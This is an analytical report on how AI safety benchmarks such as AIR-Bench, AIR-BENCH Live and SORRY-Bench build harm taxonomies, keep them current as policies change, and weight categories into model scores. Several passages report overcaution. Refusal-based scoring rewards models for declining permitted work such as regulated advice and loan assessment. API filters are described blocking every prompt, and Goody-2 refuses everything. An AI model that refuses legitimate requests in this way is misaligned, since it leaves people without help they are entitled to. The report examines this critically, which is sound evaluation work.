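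### How catch-all and very broad categories hide orphans

AIR 2024 has a similar category, "other unlawful/criminal activities". According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, it is one of only four third-level categories that appear in every company policy in the study. The clause makes sense in a policy, since no company can list every crime. In a taxonomy, it gives every request for help with a crime a category, so only requests that are harmful but legal can be left without one.

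SORRY-Bench's ten prompts on environmental crimes would go into this catch-all. If we count them as prompts without a category, the rough guess for AIR 2024 rises from 30 to 40 of the 440 prompts, or from 6.8% to 9.1%. Some of SORRY-Bench's other crime prompts might go there too.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the successor to AIR-Bench, keeps the catch-all category and still generates its prompts category by category. It also checks new government rules against the taxonomy, which could in principle show what share of policy clauses, rather than prompts, fit no existing category. But the paper reports only that 31 clauses led to 21 new leaf categories, not how many clauses it checked, so that share can't be calculated.

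Its procedure would also fail to count some clauses that fit no category. A filter first discards any clause that doesn't mention a concrete harm of a familiar kind, such as weapons or fraud, so it could remove a rule about a harm that nobody had thought of. A language model then has to match each part of the remaining clauses to an existing leaf category or propose a new leaf under one of the 45 existing third-level categories. It can't answer that a clause fits none of the 45, and any larger change to the taxonomy has to be made by hand.

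For UnifiedBench, a Brazilian project that merged AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, de Sá and colleagues assigned each of the 800 prompts they took from the three datasets to one of seven categories. It at first appears to be another fixed scheme that worked well for inherited prompts. They describe the categories as based on a framework on attacks against AI from NIST, the US standards institute.

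However, the framework supplies only one broad class, "misuse", with no subdivisions. De Sá and colleagues derived the seven categories from the lists that came with the datasets, so the absence of prompts without a category is another in-sample result.

The paper says that all the prompts involve some form of unlawful conduct, so its last-resort category, "Illegal", could have taken any of them, and no prompt would have been left without a category. Two annotators independently read each AdvBench prompt and tried the specific categories first, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed or how many prompts ended up under "Illegal". The team removed HarmBench's own catch-all, "General Harm", and moved its prompts to more specific categories by hand, but kept "Illegal" as a catch-all.

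A broad category can have this effect even if it isn't named "other". A taxonomy with the single category "harmful requests" would have no orphans, but it would be useless. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, 67% of the safety-related prompts fall under one category, "Illicit". The paper uses its categories only to present results, so OpenAI may well sort prompts more finely elsewhere. Still, an orphan rate for a list like this would be almost uninformative, and any orphan rate is easier to interpret next to the share of prompts in the largest category.

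Putting prompts without a category into "Other" does less damage if the only goal is to tell safe text from unsafe text. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of their Aegis 2.0 guardrail with nine extra categories listed separately and another with all nine folded into "Other". They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The version with separate categories scored slightly higher, at 0.803 against 0.787. After the team added examples of refusals to the training data, it scored slightly lower, at 0.808 against 0.813. The paper credits the more detailed taxonomy with better accuracy, but differences this small and inconsistent don't really support that. The main drawback of using "Other" is that a developer can't tell whether the model has a problem with malware or with copyright.

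### Estimating the harms nobody has collected yet

A builder can estimate how often new prompts will fall outside a list before collecting any. The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. For prompts it becomes:

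chance that the next prompt needs a new category ≈ categories with exactly one prompt ÷ all prompts

Suppose a team derives 40 categories from 1,000 prompts, and six of the categories contain only one prompt each. The estimated share of new prompts that fit none of the categories is 6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6%, so the team should expect about three among the next 500.

This works because each prompt can be removed in turn and checked against the categories that the other 999 would have produced. Only the six prompts that are alone in their categories would be left without one, which is 6 of 1,000 cases.

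The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the categories are, though. If the team moves the six lone prompts into "other harmful requests", no category has exactly one prompt and the estimate drops to zero, even though the team has learned nothing new about unseen harms.

The formula also assumes that every prompt is drawn at random from the same source. Pooled red-teaming datasets violate this assumption, mostly in ways that make the estimate too low.

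Copied prompts are one problem because they can lower the estimate without adding anything new. If the team adds a dataset of 100 prompts that all repeat existing ones, including reworded versions of four of the six lone prompts, only two categories still have a single prompt, and the estimate falls to 2 ÷ 1,100, or 0.18%. Real pools contain such copies, as the overlap between JailbreakBench and its predecessors shows.

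Quotas are a worse problem for the formula. JailbreakBench has ten prompts in each of its ten categories, and Xie and colleagues also used ten for each of their 44. No category in either benchmark has exactly one prompt, so the formula gives zero for both. It also gives zero for AIR-Bench, which has several prompts in every leaf category. These zeros result from decisions about how many prompts to write, so they don't measure how many harms are missing.

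Finally, new prompts may come from a different source than the dataset used to build the taxonomy. Malware was one of the rarer categories in Aegis 2.0, but it came up often when Ghosh and colleagues ran their guardrail on WildGuardMix. A team relying on Aegis alone would have badly underestimated how common malware requests were in WildGuardMix, and it could likewise miss a harm that is absent from Aegis but common elsewhere.

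### A test with a held-out dataset

A more informative test would be to hold out a whole dataset, build the list of categories from the others, and count the held-out prompts that fit none of them. Among UnifiedBench's source datasets, only JailbreakBench had categories for economic harm and government decision-making, which hold 20 of JailbreakBench's 100 prompts. If the list had been built from AdvBench and HarmBench alone, all 20 might have lacked a category of their own.

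De Sá and colleagues put these prompts into broader categories instead, which brings the number of orphans down to zero. The same prompts can therefore produce a rate of 20% or 0%, depending on how loose a fit the builder accepts. A fair test has to settle that question before anyone looks at the results. It could run as follows:

1. Choose a dataset to hold out, and remove any prompts that copy or reword prompts in the other datasets.
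2. Have two people read the remaining prompts and set aside those that are harmless or too vague to judge. Both lists then face the same prompts.
3. Build the bottom-up list from the other datasets and the top-down list from policies, with about the same number of categories. The builders must not see the held-out prompts. They write a definition for each category and then stop making changes.
4. Have two new people independently sort the held-out prompts under each list. For each prompt they choose a named category, a catch-all or "fits nothing". They also keep its original label, as *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* does, so that others can redo the sorting.
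5. Repeat the test with each dataset held out in turn, and report the range of results.

Prompts in catch-all categories need a line of their own in the results, because they can change which list wins. Here are some invented results for 180 clearly harmful prompts:

| | Bottom-up list | Top-down list |
|---|---|---|
| Named category | 165 | 150 |
| Catch-all category | 3 | 27 |
| Fits nothing | 12 | 3 |
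| Orphan rate | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Orphan rate if catch-all prompts count as orphans | 8.3% | 16.7% |

The top-down list leaves a much smaller share of prompts without a category than the bottom-up list, but a much larger share if prompts in the catch-all category also count as uncategorized. A paper that published only one of these rates could support either approach, depending on which rate it chose.

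The held-out set also has to be fairly large. If a list has a category for every one of *n* randomly chosen prompts, the true share of prompts without a category could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. For a dataset of 100 prompts, such as JailbreakBench, that is about 3%.

The choice of dataset could also decide the outcome. I expect a bottom-up list to do better on another red-teaming dataset, since these datasets borrow so much from one another, and a top-down list to do better on ordinary office requests such as screening loan applicants. Neither expectation has been tested. Conversations with real users would not favour either approach as clearly, but most are harmless, so finding the rarer harms would take a lot of reading. Based on the share that Yu and colleagues give for WildChat, 10,000 requests would contain roughly five self-harm requests.

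## What happens to the categories when policies change?

Top-down taxonomies are based on rules that companies and governments keep rewriting. Bottom-up taxonomies seem less affected, since old prompts stay the same when a law changes. There is little evidence because few teams have published two versions of a harm taxonomy, but AIR 2024 and SORRY-Bench both have later versions to compare.

### Three measures of stability

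Categories, labels and scores each need their own measure:

category retention = old categories that keep their name and meaning ÷ all old categories

relabelling rate = common prompts whose category changes ÷ all common prompts

score change = a model's new score on the common prompts − its old score on them

Common prompts are those that appear in both versions. Without that restriction, the score could change just because the new prompts are harder.

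When Taxonomy B, the invented example from the start of the report, merges its three hate-speech categories into one, retention is 70% (7 of 10 categories) and the relabelling rate is 20% (18 of 90 labelled prompts).

Suppose a model answers all the hate-speech prompts and refuses everything else. It refuses 72 of 90 prompts, or 80%, in both versions of the benchmark. But if the score is the average of the categories' refusal rates, it rises from 70% (7 of 10 categories) to 87.5% (7 of 8), although the model's answers are the same. Anyone reporting a score change should therefore state how the benchmark averages its results.

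Retention ignores new categories, which have to be counted separately. It also rewards a list that never removes anything.

### Rules that disappeared

OpenAI rewrote its usage policy in January 2024. According to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, the new version dropped the rules on violent depictions and on military uses and described some kinds of fraud in less detail. It also said more about political manipulation, misrepresentation and defamation.

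AIR 2024 kept "depicting violence" and "military and warfare" as third-level categories because it takes the union of its sources, which include OpenAI's superseded 2023 policy. A taxonomy based only on OpenAI's current policy would have lost both categories and gained "deterring democratic participation". Pooling many documents makes the list much more stable than any one of its sources.

A model can lose points for following its developer's current rules. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, the 2026 successor to AIR-Bench, GPT-4o scores 0.31 for military and warfare, where a score of 1 means refusing every request. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, after dropping its ban on military use. The low score may partly reflect that policy choice and partly a failure of training, but the benchmark can't separate the two.

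"Disempowering workers" is a clearer test because its only source was the US executive order of October 2023.

That order is no longer in force. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, reports that Executive Order 14148 revoked it on 20 January 2025. (The Federal Register published the revoking order as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).)

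The category was still in *AIR-BENCH Live* in July 2026, 18 months later, and models still receive a score for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gets 1.00, GPT-4o gets 0.12 and Mistral Large gets 0.00. The effect on overall scores is tiny, since its four leaf categories make up only 1.2% of the list. Removing them would raise GPT-4o's overall score from 0.57 to about 0.575:

(335 × 0.57 − 4 × 0.12) ÷ 331 ≈ 0.575

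Whether to remove the category depends on what the benchmark is for. A company that wants to check its compliance with current rules has no use for a test based on a revoked order. But revoking the order doesn't make excessive surveillance any less harmful to workers, so a benchmark of harms has good reason to keep the category. However, users of the benchmark can't tell from the category list that the order behind this category was revoked.

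### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The changelog to OpenAI's usage policy lists two changes in 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In January the company clarified what applicable laws prohibit, and in October it replaced its separate rules with one set for all products.

The October version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits non-consensual intimate content and the development, procurement and use of weapons, including conventional ones. It also prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in 13 sensitive areas, including housing, credit, migration and national security.

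*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that Anthropic announced policy revisions in August 2025 that, like OpenAI's, stress human oversight in areas such as law, health care, finance and insurance.

OpenAI changed its rules again on 20 November 2026. According to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), it clarified the protections for children and teenagers and the requirements for high-stakes uses. It also added its existing national security principles to the policy, so national security and law enforcement uses now have approval requirements.

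OpenAI's position on military work has changed repeatedly since 2023. The company dropped a specific prohibition, and its current policy requires approval for some related uses. A category called "prohibited military use" would have become inaccurate when the prohibition was dropped, but one called "military use" would still describe the same topic.

EU law has changed too, mostly in its timing. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026. The package postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from August 2028.

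These delays don't require any change to a list of harms, because a risk such as automated credit decisions is the same in 2027 as in 2026. A benchmark that reports which of its categories are legally binding would need new dates.

The same package also made a substantive change to the Act, which from 2 December 2026 prohibits certain uses of AI to produce non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Stability AI was the only company in AIR 2024 with a specific rule on non-consensual nudity, so a builder who included only categories found in at least two companies' policies would have left this one out in 2024 and had to add it by 2026.

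The union rule looks wasteful for including "disempowering workers", which lost its only source, but including non-consensual nudity looks like a good decision, because that category gained a major company policy and an EU prohibition. In 2024, nobody could have predicted from the number of sources how either category would change.

### How AIR-BENCH Live follows new rules

The AIR 2024 team said it intended to update the taxonomy as policies changed. *AIR-BENCH Live* automates much of that work with language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini:

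1. A program crawls 16 government and policy sources, including Congress.gov, the EU AI Office, China's internet regulator and NIST. The model extracts clauses, translates them into English and records their date and origin.
2. A keyword filter keeps only clauses that mention a familiar kind of harm and removes text about things like committees and budgets. A second check asks whether a benchmark could test the harm. The program then drops duplicates, and a person reviews what is left.
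3. The model splits each clause into separate risks and works down the taxonomy from the broadest level, using a short summary of each category. It either matches a risk to an existing leaf category or proposes a new one in that branch.
4. Another model compares every match and proposal with the full list of leaf categories, to catch duplicates in other branches. A person reviews the results.
5. The program attaches the matched clauses to their categories, adds the new categories and generates prompts for them. It also rewrites the summaries in every branch that changed.

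The first run added 21 leaf categories, raising the total from 314 to 335. The new categories include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks, election manipulation with synthetic media, and violations of children's privacy. Of the 31 clauses they are based on, 17 came from the United States, six from China, and the other eight from Canada, the EU, the UK, the OECD and international safety commitments.

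Some of the list's growth probably comes from a looser choice of sources rather than from new rules. Ten of the clauses come from NIST's Generative AI Profile, which is voluntary guidance. AIR 2024 focused on government policies with at least some binding restrictions and might well have left the profile out.

The paper describes the new categories as harms with "genuinely new mechanisms". That description fits the theft of model weights better than it fits children's privacy. AIR 2024 already had 72 leaf categories for privacy, so the children's privacy category may mostly subdivide an old topic.

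#### What the update process can't do

All 314 old leaf categories remain (100% retention). This is expected because the process can only add leaf categories, and the paper describes no procedure for removing one.

The process would probably miss a revocation. An order that revokes other orders typically lists them by number and title, without naming any harm, so the keyword filter would discard it as procedural text. If the text got through, the model could only match it to an existing category or propose a new one.

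The process also does not cover company policies, although most of AIR 2024's sources were company policies. It would have missed OpenAI's revisions of October 2025 and November 2026. A category based only on a company's past prohibition can therefore stay on the list indefinitely without anyone checking the company's current rules.

A category's meaning could also slowly shift while its name stays the same, because the classifying model decides where a clause belongs using summaries that are rewritten as new clauses arrive. Retention based on names would still be 100%. A builder could check for this shift by reclassifying a fixed set of old clauses after every update and counting how many change category. The paper doesn't report such a test.

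#### New prompts and old scores

The other two measures can't be calculated for *AIR-BENCH Live* because it replaced every old prompt. For each leaf category, the model drafts eight prompts in the style of randomly chosen personas and keeps five. It then adds versions that appeal to authority, and a second model translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

The paper compares 14 models on the English prompts of both versions, using the same judge. The average score fell by 0.06. The score of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, fell from 0.81 to 0.62, moving it from fourth place to ninth, while Llama 3.3 70B's score rose slightly.

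The paper attributes the fall to harder prompts. The new version also has 21 extra categories, but they make up only 6.3% of its prompts. Even if every model had complied with all of those prompts, they would have lowered the average by no more than about 0.045. For Kimi K2, they could account for at most about 0.05 of the 0.19 fall. The rewritten prompts must therefore explain most of Kimi K2's fall and at least some of the average fall.

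Exam boards change their questions each year, but they often repeat some old ones to put the results on a common scale. A benchmark could also keep one old prompt per category. The old prompts would gradually become less useful as developers trained on them, but for a version or two they would show whether a lower score came from the model or from the test.

### How SORRY-Bench changed

Xie and colleagues first released SORRY-Bench in June 2024 with 45 categories and 450 prompts. The current version has 44 categories and 440 prompts. The only category missing is "Impersonation", which covered pretending to be another person or organisation without consent.

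The dataset card for SORRY-Bench (2025) gives two reasons for the removal, neither related to a change in policy: the category's definition was ambiguous, and most models "more or less fulfill such requests".

The first reason is sound, because impersonation overlaps with fraud and a request to write in the style of a celebrity may be harmless. The second reason, that models comply with these requests, is weaker, because dropping a category on those grounds makes the benchmark easier exactly where models refuse least. Compliance can't have been decisive on its own, because the average compliance rate is at least 50% in eight of the categories that remain. One of these is legal advice, which most models help with.

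Removing a category has a limited effect on overall scores because each category has only ten prompts. GPT-4o complies with 30% of the 440 current prompts, or 132. If it had complied with all ten impersonation prompts, its rate under the old version would have been 142 of 450, or 31.6%. Removing those prompts can therefore have lowered its compliance rate by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Removing impersonation, which was category 12, also lowered the numbers of the 33 later categories by one. Category 25 used to be human elimination and world domination, and is now advice on adult content. Category 45 used to be advice on operating dangerous machinery, and is now "Others" in GPT-4's current sorting instructions.

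If the remaining 440 prompts are unchanged, as the card suggests, their relabelling rate is 0% by name but 75% by number, because 330 of them are in a renumbered category. A team that stored only the numbers and then updated its category list would mislabel those 330 prompts. It could easily prevent this by giving each category a permanent identifier and never reusing it.

Both versions of Xie and colleagues' SORRY-Bench are still in use. A Stanford database of benchmark results lists 450 items, the size of the first release. PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for red-teaming AI systems, loads the 44-category version. Anyone comparing scores from different sources has to check which version each score comes from.

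| | SORRY-Bench, first release to current version | AIR-Bench 2024 to *AIR-BENCH Live* |
|---|---|---|
| Old leaf categories kept | 44 of 45 (98%) | 314 of 314 (100%) |
| New leaf categories | 0 | 21 |
| Relabelling rate | 0% by name, if the prompts are unchanged | No common prompts |
| Score change on common prompts | Not reported | No common prompts |

These figures don't show that either approach is more stable. The two SORRY-Bench versions are about nine months apart, while the other two are two years apart, and each benchmark's team decided what to keep. A fairer test would apply the same policy changes to both kinds of taxonomy and count how many categories had to change.

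A bottom-up list still arguably needs fewer changes when policies change. No category in SORRY-Bench depends on a particular law, so revoking a law can't leave a category without a source. But some of the datasets it draws on took their categories from company policies, so old rules can remain in it unnoticed. AIR 2024 at least records which document each category came from.

Bottom-up lists also go out of date when new harms appear, even if no policy changes. One such harm is the deepfake abuse in the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected. Xie and colleagues write that new risks may keep emerging and that their taxonomy and dataset may need regular revision with help from the community.

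### Separating a category from its permission

SORRY-Bench handles policy differences by treating a category as a topic that some developers may want a model to refuse, and whether a model should refuse it is a separate decision. Its dataset card invites users to choose their own categories and describes the first 24, which cover hate speech and crimes, as those people usually consider more prominent. PyRIT lets users filter by category when they load the dataset.

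With this separation, a policy change affects only the setting. OpenAI's May 2024 guidelines allowed models to discuss adult topics. Xie and colleagues found that most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had rejected most requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o mostly answered them. GPT-4o still refused every request for sexually explicit content, which the guidelines didn't allow. The benchmark could show that the model had changed on one topic and not the other because it has a separate category for each, rather than a single category for "sexual content".

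Stable categories also make it possible to compare successive models from one developer. Llama 2 70B complied with 12% of the prompts and Llama 3 70B with 35%. Among Google's models, compliance fell from 33% for Gemini Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that such differences reflect developers' changing values and policies. That is plausible, but the figures alone can't prove it, because training methods also changed.

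Switching categories off makes scores harder to compare. Suppose a model complies with 132 of the 440 prompts, including nine of the ten on adult content. If its developer switches that category off, the compliance rate falls from 30% to 123 of 430, or 28.6%. Another developer might switch off five categories and get a much larger improvement. A published score should therefore include the full result and a list of the categories switched off.

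A simple on/off switch is also too crude for many recent rules. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows some national security uses only with approval and some automated decisions only with human review. To test a conditional rule, a builder needs at least two versions of a prompt, one that meets the condition and one that doesn't, and should expect different answers.

### Keeping a dated record of the rules

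Dhiman proposes a more formal separation between categories and legal provisions for companies that have to follow several AI governance frameworks at once. The proposal covers the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Its eight "regulation-stable" domains, such as data governance, human oversight and monitoring after release, are meant to stay fixed while their links to specific legal provisions change.

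Those links are stored in a machine-readable file under version control, which programmers use to track changes to their code. Each control, meaning a measure the company takes, is linked to the provision it addresses and to the evidence that the company has complied. If the EU postpones a deadline, the company updates the record without changing the domains.

The domains themselves would not work as a harm taxonomy because they describe what an organisation should do rather than what a user might ask a model for. Nobody has tested the proposal in a real company over time, and Dhiman describes it as conceptual.

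The domains may also be stable mainly because they are broad. "Robustness, accuracy and security" can cover almost any new technical rule. The domains are worst at handling the one recent EU change that named a specific harm, the new prohibitions on sexual imagery. These prohibitions belong to Article 5 of the AI Act, which Dhiman's table of the eight domains doesn't link to any domain.

The dated links are the more useful idea for a benchmark. A harm taxonomy could keep its categories fixed and record separately when each rule applied:

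| Harm category | Rule that covers it | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowering workers | US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 |
| Military and warfare | OpenAI's 2023 usage policy | In force in 2023 | 10 January 2024 |
| Non-consensual nudity | OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy | 29 October 2025 | Revised 20 November 2026 |
| Non-consensual nudity | EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 December 2026 | None set |

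With such a record, one set of prompts can produce one result for every harm on the list and another for only the harms that a given company or government prohibits on a given date. "Disempowering workers" would always count towards the first result, but for the United States it would stop counting towards the second after January 2025, unless another US rule covered it.

*AIR-BENCH Live* already has much of what this requires. It stores the new clauses with the leaf categories they support, records when each clause was published, and can divide its prompts by jurisdiction. The paper doesn't mention a field for a rule's end date or for whether the rule is still in force. Adding one would be simple, but someone would have to keep it up to date by looking for repeals as carefully as for new laws.

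## Does the choice of taxonomy change a model's score?

The choice of taxonomy can change a model's score even if the model gives the same answers. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts for every leaf category, and its overall score is the share of prompts that a model complies with. A topic that the taxonomy splits into ten leaf categories therefore counts ten times as much as a topic with only one.

### How leaf counts set the weights

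If every leaf category has equally many prompts, the total is a weighted average:

total = sum over all domains of (domain's leaf categories ÷ all leaf categories) × model's score in the domain

AIR 2024 and SORRY-Bench then have these weights:

| Taxonomy | Domain | Leaf categories | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | System and operational risks | 38 | 12% |
| AIR 2024 | Content safety risks | 79 | 25% |
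| AIR 2024 | Societal risks | 52 | 17% |
| AIR 2024 | Legal and rights-related risks | 145 | 46% |
| SORRY-Bench | Hate speech generation | 5 | 11% |
| SORRY-Bench | Assistance with crimes or torts | 19 | 43% |
| SORRY-Bench | Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench | Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 11% |

The domains don't correspond one to one. Fraud and self-harm are both in SORRY-Bench's domain for crimes or torts, for example, while AIR 2024 has fraud under societal risks and self-harm under content safety. Narrower topics are easier to compare:

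| Topic | Weight in AIR 2024 | Weight in SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 60 of 314 (19.1%) | 1 of 44 (2.3%) |
| Harm to children | 7 of 314 (2.2%) | 1 of 44 (2.3%) |
| Self-harm | 3 of 314 (1.0%) | 1 of 44 (2.3%) |
| Legal, medical and financial advice | 3 of 314 (1.0%) | 3 of 44 (6.8%) |

Most of these weights are unintended. AIR 2024 gives privacy 23% of the total weight because it pairs each of eight activities with each of nine types of data. Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons have one leaf category each, which together make up 1.3%.

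### One model, three totals

Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests in AIR 2024's 132 crossed categories for privacy and discrimination, and 90% of requests everywhere else. If all leaf categories count equally, it scores:

(132 × 60% + 182 × 90%) ÷ 314 = 77.4%

But privacy and discrimination are only two of the 16 second-level categories. If those count equally, the score is:

(2 × 60% + 14 × 90%) ÷ 16 = 86.3%

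On SORRY-Bench, counting one category for discrimination and one for personal data, the same behaviour would give:

(2 × 60% + 42 × 90%) ÷ 44 = 88.6%

The ranking can change too. A second model that refuses 85% of requests on every topic would beat the first model on the leaf-category total but lose to it on the other two.

Averaging the second-level categories isn't neutral either, because it gives defamation, which has three leaf categories, as much weight as violence and extremism, which has 24.

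### How AIR-Bench's leaderboard averages

The public AIR-Bench leaderboard runs on HELM, Stanford's open-source framework for testing language models. Zeng and colleagues calculate each category's score as the mean over all its prompts, but they don't give a formula for the overall score. CRFM HELM's *Metrics* documentation lists a scoring function for AIR-Bench that works on one response at a time, so the overall score is probably also a mean over all prompts.

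In that case the weights depend on the number of prompts in each leaf category, which varies from 15 to 30. Since there are 5,694 prompts, the 132 crossed categories must have between 35% and 52% of them. The first model in the example would score between 74% and 80%, still well below the 86.3% it gets from second-level categories.

Stanford NLP (2024) hosts leaderboard files with separate score tables for all four levels of the taxonomy, so anyone who prefers other weights can recalculate the total.

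A model's score also depends on how the benchmark counts half points. Zeng and colleagues mainly report the refusal rate, which counts only answers with a full score of 1, whereas *AIR-BENCH Live* averages all the scores, including the 0.5 for evasive answers. A model that evaded every question would get 0% by the first method and 0.50 by the second.

### Evidence from real models

Choosing different categories from the same benchmark can change a model's score a lot. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku refused 89% of AIR-Bench's prompts overall. On the 11 categories that Zeng and colleagues match to the EU AI Act's high-risk and unacceptable uses, the Claude 3 models refused an average of about 71% of prompts.

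Changing the category weights can also reverse a ranking. *AIR-BENCH Live* tests each model with two prompts per leaf category in four languages, so all 335 leaf categories count equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.60 and Kimi K2 0.58. If the 43 categories in the published results table count equally instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls to 0.56 and Kimi K2 stays at 0.58.

Discrimination explains most of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.63 there and Kimi K2 scores 0.49. If the topic still has 60 leaf categories, it adds about 0.025 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead:

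(60 ÷ 335) × (0.63 − 0.49) ≈ 0.025

This is more than the whole gap between the two models. (A gap of 0.02 is small enough that a different sample of prompts might also have reversed it.)

Comparisons between benchmarks are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues list published scores from several benchmarks next to their SORRY-Bench scores. An older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 11% of SORRY-Bench's prompts and 33% of HarmBench's, while Llama 2 70B complied with 12% and 3%. Across the 17 models with scores on both, the rank correlation is about 0.75 (1 would mean the same order), so the two benchmarks mostly agree, with some large exceptions. The exceptions can't be attributed to the taxonomies alone, because the prompts and judges also differ.

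Scores can change even when the taxonomy stays the same. Inspect Evals' *AIR Bench*, a public version of the test, used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, while the original paper used the May release. The refusal rates differed by about 10% overall.

### When refusing may be the wrong answer

Both benchmarks treat a refusal as the safe answer in every category, but in some categories this is debatable. AIR-Bench's clearest examples are automated decisions and advice in regulated industries, which are also the two categories where models score lowest on *AIR-BENCH Live*. These are the July 2026 results for seven of its 14 models:

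| Model | Overall | Automated decisions | Regulated advice | Overall without these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

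The last column is a recalculation that assumes the two categories still have 15 leaf categories between them, as they did in AIR 2024. Dropping the two categories raises these scores by only one to three points, but that is enough to remove Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.

It is unclear whether the low scores are a problem. A bank might ask a model to assess a loan application and then have a loan officer check the result. Refusing would protect nobody in that case, but it could prevent harm if the bank rejected applicants automatically. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark treats the model as the entire system, although a real system may have human oversight or other checks.

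Advice raises a similar problem. A wrong answer about medication can injure someone, but a refusal can also hurt a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 for regulated advice, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it is more careful than Kimi K2 or just less helpful.

AIR 2024 also has 12 leaf categories, 3.8% of the total, for the Chinese rules on "disrupting social order". A model gains points for refusing requests in these categories, even where *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* calls the rule censorship. Claude Haiku 4.5 gets a perfect 1.00 on them.

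Disputed categories make up a much larger share of SORRY-Bench. Its five categories for unqualified advice, which include medical and legal advice, contain 50 requests, or 11% of the total. Xie and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Flash complied with less than 10% of all requests. If it had answered these 50 instead of refusing them, that rate would have more than doubled.

The 15 categories for potentially inappropriate topics bring the share to 20 of 44, or 45%. Not everything in them is harmless, since they include fake news, but developers disagree about many of the topics. Consider two invented models:

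- Model A refuses every request for hate speech or help with crimes, and answers everything else. It complies with 200 of 440 prompts, or 45%.
- Model B helps with half of the requests for hate speech and crimes, and refuses everything else. It complies with 120 of 440 prompts, or 27%.

By its total, Model B looks much safer than Model A, although most people would surely rather have Model A on the market.

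### Perfect scores from a filter

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 1.00 in *AIR-BENCH Live* because filters in OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs blocked every prompt before it reached the model.

The blocks are evidence about the product but not about how the model behaves, since a filter can protect people whatever the model behind it would have done. The model's own behavior matters if a customer gets access with weaker filters.

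It is also odd that the filters blocked everything, including requests for financial advice and loan decisions, because many ordinary customers would complain if this happened to them. Perhaps the filters were triggered by hundreds of harmful prompts coming from one account, rather than by the content of each prompt. The paper doesn't test this or measure how many harmless requests the filters block.

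Filters also affected the 2024 results. When Google's safety filter blocked a prompt, Zeng and colleagues gave the Gemini model a score of 1 without using the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked behind only the Claude models, and its filter may partly explain its high rank.

### Totals and category scores

A total score is most informative when two models are tested on the same benchmark and the gap between them is large. Claude Haiku 4.5 beats Mistral Large in all 43 categories of the *AIR-BENCH Live* results, so no weighting of those categories could reverse their order. When each model leads in some categories, the order depends on the weights, so the choice of weights needs to be justified.

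A total score from any of these benchmarks can't show that a model is safe in general. It doesn't account for severity or for harms missing from the taxonomy, and it can't distinguish good judgement from refusing too much. Xie and colleagues point out that Goody-2, a chatbot that always refuses, would rank as the safest model on SORRY-Bench.

Less extreme versions of this problem are common. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, in the newsletter tairc, reports that on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.878). It cautions that the prompts were synthetic and that the models have changed since.

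A second score for harmless requests shows the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that only sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. Scale Labs reports separate scores for risk and excessive refusal on the leaderboard for its FORTRESS benchmark, but ranks models by risk alone.

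Results by category let readers apply their own weights and show weaknesses that a high total hides, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.21 for automated decisions. This will matter more as totals approach the maximum. A Stanford database already lists the 2024 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, for which it now has results from 66 models, as saturated, a label for tests that no longer separate the best models well.

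Even a category score can hide large differences. In the 2024 test, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 70% of requests for automated decisions overall, but it refused more than 90% of those about insurance and less than 20% of those about housing or employment.

Testing only in English can also hide differences between models. On English prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.65, just ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 0.64. Across all four languages, Gemini's score drops to 0.53, while Llama's stays at 0.64.

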